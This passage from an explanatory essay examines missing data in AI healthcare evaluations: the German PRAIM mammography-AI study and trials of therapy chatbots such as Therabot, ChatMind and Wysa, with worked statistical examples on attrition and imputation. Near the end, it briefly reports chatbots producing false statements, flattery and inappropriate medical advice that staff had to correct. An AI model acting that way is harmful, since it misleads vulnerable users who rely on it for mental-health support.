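Missing verification is harder to repair in PRAIM, a German study more than four times as large as MASAI. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) compared 260,739 women whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using AI support to 201,079 women whose scans were read without it. The radiologists chose whether to use AI for each scan, so the two groups were not randomized.

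Radiologists could see in their worklist which scans the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those scans with the AI software and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, the AI group contained more easy scans. Eisemann and colleagues called this a severe selection bias and changed their analysis plan to deal with it.

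The researchers adjusted for the AI's tag and for which radiologists had read the scan, and gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +18% |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

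The adjustment more than doubles the apparent gain in detection and turns an increase in recalls into a slight decrease. It is probably an improvement, because the AI had scored every scan, including those in the control group, and the researchers could use these scores to identify the easy ones. They also tested the method on a comparison where the true difference should be zero and estimated a difference of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −10% to +12%, so a fairly large bias could remain.

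PRAIM followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to record the results of recalls but not to count interval cancers, so it can't measure sensitivity. In the adjusted results, the AI group had one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. *In situ* cancers made up 0.6 of that increase, a larger share than in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern. The researchers also excluded 666 women with missing outcomes, only 0.1% of the total but more than twice the roughly 260 extra cancers that the adjusted difference implies for the AI group.

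The AI's "safety net" showed a warning when a radiologist judged a scan clear but the AI rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, and rejected the other 1,156. Verification is missing for the women whose warnings were rejected. If 4% of these women had cancer, radiologists dismissed about 46 correct warnings, but if none did, the rejections spared women unnecessary tests.

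Eisemann and colleagues plan to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up. Finding the interval cancers will be difficult because Germany has strict data protection rules and 11 separate cancer registries. Heinze, Czwikla and colleagues (2023), in *German mammography screening program*, found published interval cancer rates for only two of the 16 federal states. They instead used health insurance claims to estimate the programme's sensitivity at 70% to 72%.

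Radiologists in PRAIM chose which scans to read with AI, whereas MASAI assigned women at random. Even with a complete count of interval cancers, a difference between PRAIM's groups could come from that choice, and the evaluator would still have to rely on the same adjustment.

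## Therapy chatbots and the people who stop answering

Trials of therapy chatbots depend on questionnaires in which participants rate their own symptoms. People who stop answering may have recovered, lost interest or become worse. No registry records how depressed they feel, whereas a cancer registry can reveal a missed tumour even if a patient never speaks to the researchers again.

### Leaving the chatbot and leaving the study

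A participant can stop using the chatbot, stop answering the questionnaires, or do both.

| | Answers the final questionnaire | Doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps using the chatbot | Outcome known | Outcome missing, but staff could read the chats |
| Stops using the chatbot | Outcome known | Outcome missing, and no chats to read |

Neither kind of leaving shows whether a person has improved. A woman who stops chatting after ten days may feel well again, be tired of getting the same advice, or have felt worse after a conversation about something painful. People may stop reporting their symptoms because they have recovered and see little reason to continue, or because they are severely depressed and lack the energy.

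Usage records don't show whether people who stopped answering got better or worse, because heavy use can be a good or a bad sign. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial with 995 students in which those who used the chatbot more also improved more. Yesil's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) describes a year-long chatbot trial with 400 pregnant women and new parents in which heavier users slept longer but were more anxious. If anxious people turn to a chatbot more often, a user who stops may be getting better.

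Of the 336 students with access to the chatbot, 61% were still active in week 12, so about 131 had stopped using it. ReachMD doesn't report how many skipped the final questionnaire, and that number could be very different.

### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot lost very few participants. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested Therabot, which a team at Dartmouth College had trained on therapy dialogues. The team recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

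Participants rated their symptoms at the start, after four weeks and after eight. On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the Therabot group improved by 6.1 points in four weeks and 7.9 in eight. The waiting-list group improved by 2.6 and 4.2 points, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal of the paper. At eight weeks, the Therabot group was also ahead by 0.79 standard deviations on an anxiety scale (the GAD-Q-IV) and 0.63 on a scale of concern about weight.

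Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people who used the chatbot. But people on the waiting list improved by more than half as much without it. If both groups started at the same level, the chatbot group's reduction was only about 24 percentage points larger.

About 95% of the people with access used Therabot. On average they sent 260 messages and used it on 24 days, but individual use ranged from 1 day to 60. These figures don't show when people stopped, or whether many did so once the daily prompts ended.

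Only seven of the 210 participants left over the eight weeks. The Mental Elf calls the missing data minimal, but doesn't split the seven by group or explain how the analysis filled the gaps. Neither detail could change the depression result much. That result probably rests on the 142 participants with major depression, or about 71 per group. If all seven leavers were depressed and came from the Therabot group, they would have had to worsen by an average of

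(64 × 7.93 − 71 × 4.22) ÷ 7 ≈ 30 points

to cancel the difference at eight weeks, on a scale that has only 27. The waiting list is a bigger weakness, because its members knew they were getting no treatment and this could have affected how they rated themselves.

### Trials that lost more people

Therabot's loss of 3% is unusually low. Jabir, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions*, pooled 41 randomised trials and found that 22% of people in the chatbot groups dropped out. The rate was 18% in trials of up to eight weeks and 27% in longer ones. Rates varied widely between trials, and 13 had attrition of 10% or less. Jabir and colleagues searched for trials in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so their average may not hold for newer chatbots.

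People in the chatbot groups were also somewhat more likely to leave than those in the control groups. The odds were about 1.2 times as high in short trials, where the interval just includes no difference, and 1.3 times as high in long ones. (The paper labels these figures as logarithms, but they make sense only as plain odds ratios.)

Dropout was higher in a three-week trial of ChatMind, a generative chatbot that follows solution-focused therapy. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind with ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. In the ChatMind group, 17 of 44 people completed all nine sessions, compared with 38 of 60 in the ChatGPT group. Some of that gap may come from how sessions were counted, since the ChatMind app recorded the sessions people started, while ChatGPT users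 confirmed each week that they had done theirs.

More people also dropped out of the ChatMind group. The difference in dropout between the three groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it led Kuta and colleagues to distrust a comparison of only those who finished, so they made intention to treat their main analysis. Both chatbot groups did better than the control group on the PHQ-9, by almost half a standard deviation. Neither did significantly better on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being, and ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

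Their model, like the one in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, assumes that answers are missing at random, but it is based on much less information. Participants answered only before and after the three weeks, so the only score available for a person who left is the starting one.

According to the abstract, the researchers randomly assigned 185 people, of whom 147 filled in the first questionnaire. The methods section instead describes randomising only those 147. If the abstract is right, the intention-to-treat analysis leaves out 38 people who had already been assigned to a group.

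In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* (2025), 51 of 285 participants had dropped out after a month, significantly more of them from the chatbot group. Those who dropped out had started with worse depression (9.6 against 7.0 on the PHQ-9) and worse anxiety than those who stayed. The researchers didn't run an exit survey, so they don't know why people left.

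Losing many participants can also hide a benefit. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* (2026) offered the chatbot Wysa to NHS patients waiting for therapy, and lost 30 of its 76 participants. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.6 points in both groups. If each group lost about 39% of its participants, a 5-point difference between the two groups' dropouts would shift the overall result by about 2 points. The matching averages therefore don't show that Wysa had no effect.

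### Carrying the last score forward

In a hypothetical trial, 100 people get a chatbot and 100 go on a waiting list. Thirty leave the chatbot group and ten leave the waiting-list group before the final questionnaire. Those who stay improve by 6 points with the chatbot and 3 without it, so a complete-case analysis gives a benefit of 3 points.

Let *c* be the average improvement of the chatbot leavers and *k* that of the control leavers. The average improvement is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3*c* in the whole chatbot group and 0.9 × 3 + 0.1*k* in the whole control group, so the difference is

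1.5 + 0.3*c* − 0.1*k*.

If the people who dropped out answered only the first questionnaire, carrying their last score forward means assuming they didn't change. Both *c* and *k* are then zero, and the benefit falls to 1.5 points.

This choice is cautious in the invented trial only because more people left the chatbot group. People on a waiting list often improve by themselves. In the Therabot trial, the waiting-list group gained 2.6 points by week four and 4.2 by week eight, so the rule would leave out the later gain for anyone who left after week four. It leaves out the most improvement in whichever group loses more people. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (2017), an early trial of the chatbot Woebot, 31% of the control group left and only 9% of the chatbot group, so the rule could easily have made the chatbot look better than it was.

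It also treats a guess as a measurement, so the result looks more certain than it is. Metapsy's *Domain 3*, guidance on judging the quality of therapy trials, does not accept the method.

### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation fills in the missing scores in four steps:

1. A model learns from the people who answered how final scores relate to starting scores, answers given midway and other recorded traits.
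2. For each leaver, it draws a plausible score at random from the range the model predicts.
3. The evaluator repeats the draw to make several complete copies of the data, and estimates the benefit in each.
4. She averages the estimates and adds the variation between the copies to the ordinary sampling error.

Suppose five filled-in copies of the data give benefits of 2.6, 3.1, 2.8, 3.3 and 2.7 points, each with a standard error of 0.9. The average benefit is 2.9. The variance between the copies is 0.085, which the usual formula, Rubin's rules, multiplies by 1 + 1/5 and adds to 0.9². The combined standard error is √(0.81 + 0.102), or about 0.95. An evaluator who filled the gaps only once would have reported 0.9.

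Metapsy asks researchers to impute missing scores separately for each group, using information such as scores from midway through treatment. A single model that ignored who had the chatbot would make the two groups' results more similar.

In its standard form, the method assumes that scores are missing at random. If the leavers in the invented trial resemble the stayers in every recorded trait, the model assigns them about the same improvement as the rest of their group, and the estimate is again close to 3 points. The model can adjust for leavers being more depressed at the start, as they were in the trial of topic-based chatbots, but not for the chatbot having upset them, which was not recorded.

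A variant called *jump to reference* assumes that the chatbot stopped helping people once they left. It predicts their scores as if they had been in the control group, so *c* becomes 3.

| What the evaluator assumes about the leavers | *c* | *k* | Benefit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| They improved like the stayers in their own group | 6 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Chatbot leavers improved like the control group | 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
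| Nobody who left changed | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chatbot users left because they had recovered | 9 | 3 | 3.9 |
| Chatbot users left because they were getting worse | −5 | 0 | 0 |

### How badly would the leavers have to fare?

The last row is the tipping point. If the control leavers stayed the same, the chatbot leavers would have to worsen by 5 points on average to cancel the benefit. If the control leavers improved by 3 points, like the rest of their group, the chatbot leavers would have to worsen by only 4. In general, the benefit is zero when *c* = *k*/3 − 5.

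A fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9 is large enough to matter clinically, so an average rise of 5 among the people who left would be serious. It would happen if, for example, half of the thirty got worse by 10 points and the other half didn't change. That seems unlikely if most people left out of boredom.

The result stops being statistically significant much sooner. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 6 points, about the same as in the Therabot trial, the 95% interval is roughly ±1.9 points. If the control leavers didn't change, that interval includes zero when the chatbot leavers improved by less than about 1.2 points. Reporting only the −5 would make the trial's result look more robust than it is.

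### Harm among people nobody hears from

These calculations use averages, so they don't show whether the chatbot harmed anyone, and researchers have to count harm separately. If 27 of the thirty leavers improved by 2 points each and three got worse by 18 points each, their average change would be zero.

If Therabot detected suicidal thoughts, it showed a button for calling emergency services or a crisis line. Staff also read its replies after it sent them, and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot, for instance when it gave medical advice.

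People on the waiting list had no chats to read, so there is no matching count for them. The 15 safety interventions therefore can't show whether Therabot made crises more or less common. Everyone is given the PHQ-9, which includes a question about thoughts of death or self-harm. This allows a fairer comparison, but only among people who fill it in.

The other trials relied on similar checks. ChatMind directed users to a helpline if they mentioned self-harm, while the ChatGPT group had only ChatGPT's own safeguards. Kuta and colleagues say no adverse events were reported. In the student trial, 4 of 336 chatbot users and 5 of 331 people in group therapy had a brief increase in distress, and no serious events were reported. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 users of another chatbot without a control group, and clinicians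 confirmed that its automatic safeguards had escalated cases appropriately. That check covers only what people wrote to the chatbot, so it misses anything that happened to them after they stopped writing.

"No adverse events reported" is weak evidence about people who left the study. Researchers learn of a crisis when the participant types something alarming to the chatbot, reports it in a questionnaire or contacts them. Someone who has stopped using the chatbot and answering questionnaires would have to contact the researchers, and may not want to if she blames the chatbot.

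Suppose two people who stayed in each group of the invented trial have a recorded crisis, and the trial reports a rate of 2% in both groups. If one in ten leavers also had a crisis, the true rates are 5% with the chatbot and 3% without it, even though leavers had the same crisis rate in both groups. If every leaver in one group had a crisis and none in the other did, the chatbot group's rate would be either 30 points higher than the control group's or 10 points lower, depending on which group's leavers had the crises. As in the Kenyan clinics, a few unknown outcomes can affect the result more than the few recorded events do.

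Even with perfect follow-up, seeing no events in a small trial is only weak evidence that they are rare. If *n* people have no events, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 336 students, that upper limit is 0.9%. If the researchers would have noticed a crisis only among the 205 who stayed active, the limit is 1.5%, or about one user in 68.

Larger bodies of research don't supply the missing evidence either. An August 2026 review of 119 papers catalogued 22 types of harm from chatbots but, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026), could not establish how often problems such as false statements and flattery occur or how they affect users. A review of 20 randomised trials of generative AI, summarised in Yesil's *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (2026), found minimal safety reporting and little follow-up beyond three months.

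### Do close monitoring and short trials solve the problem?

Researchers can reply that they watch participants closely and keep trials short, so few people leave and staff notice trouble quickly. The Therabot trial best supports this view. It lost seven people in eight weeks, too few for missing scores to explain its benefit for depression, and Heinz says the team was ready to step in immediately.

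Participants drop out of short trials too. The ChatMind trial had a dropout problem even though it lasted only three weeks, less than half as long as Therabot's. Jabir and colleagues found less attrition in shorter trials, but it was still 18%.

A short trial also ends before slower harms can appear, such as growing dependence on the chatbot. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) tested a version of Woebot with generative features for two weeks and did not follow its 160 participants afterwards. If a participant got worse in week three, the trial would still count her as having completed it, and the results would not include her decline.

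Monitoring has a different limit, because staff can read only what people write. About five of the 106 people offered Therabot never used it, and at least one user was active on only one day. The trial also tested Therabot together with staff who corrected mistakes and responded to crises, and an app without them might do less good and more harm. Heinz says no generative AI is ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

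The more direct remedy is to contact people who leave. *Wish you were here* (2018) used data from three trials of web-based therapy with 820 participants. At the end of treatment, 138 didn't answer, but 55 of them answered a questionnaire three months later, which gave some evidence about people who go missing. Those 55 may differ from the 83 who never replied, and their answers came three months late.

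In the invented trial, suppose the evaluator telephones the thirty chatbot leavers soon after the final questionnaire and reaches twenty, who improved by 2 points on average. If the control leavers improved by 3, the benefit disappears only if the ten she couldn't reach worsened by an average of 16 points. Before the calls, an average worsening of 4 points across all thirty would have been enough. She can also ask the twenty why they left and whether they had a crisis, but any serious harm could still have happened to the other ten.
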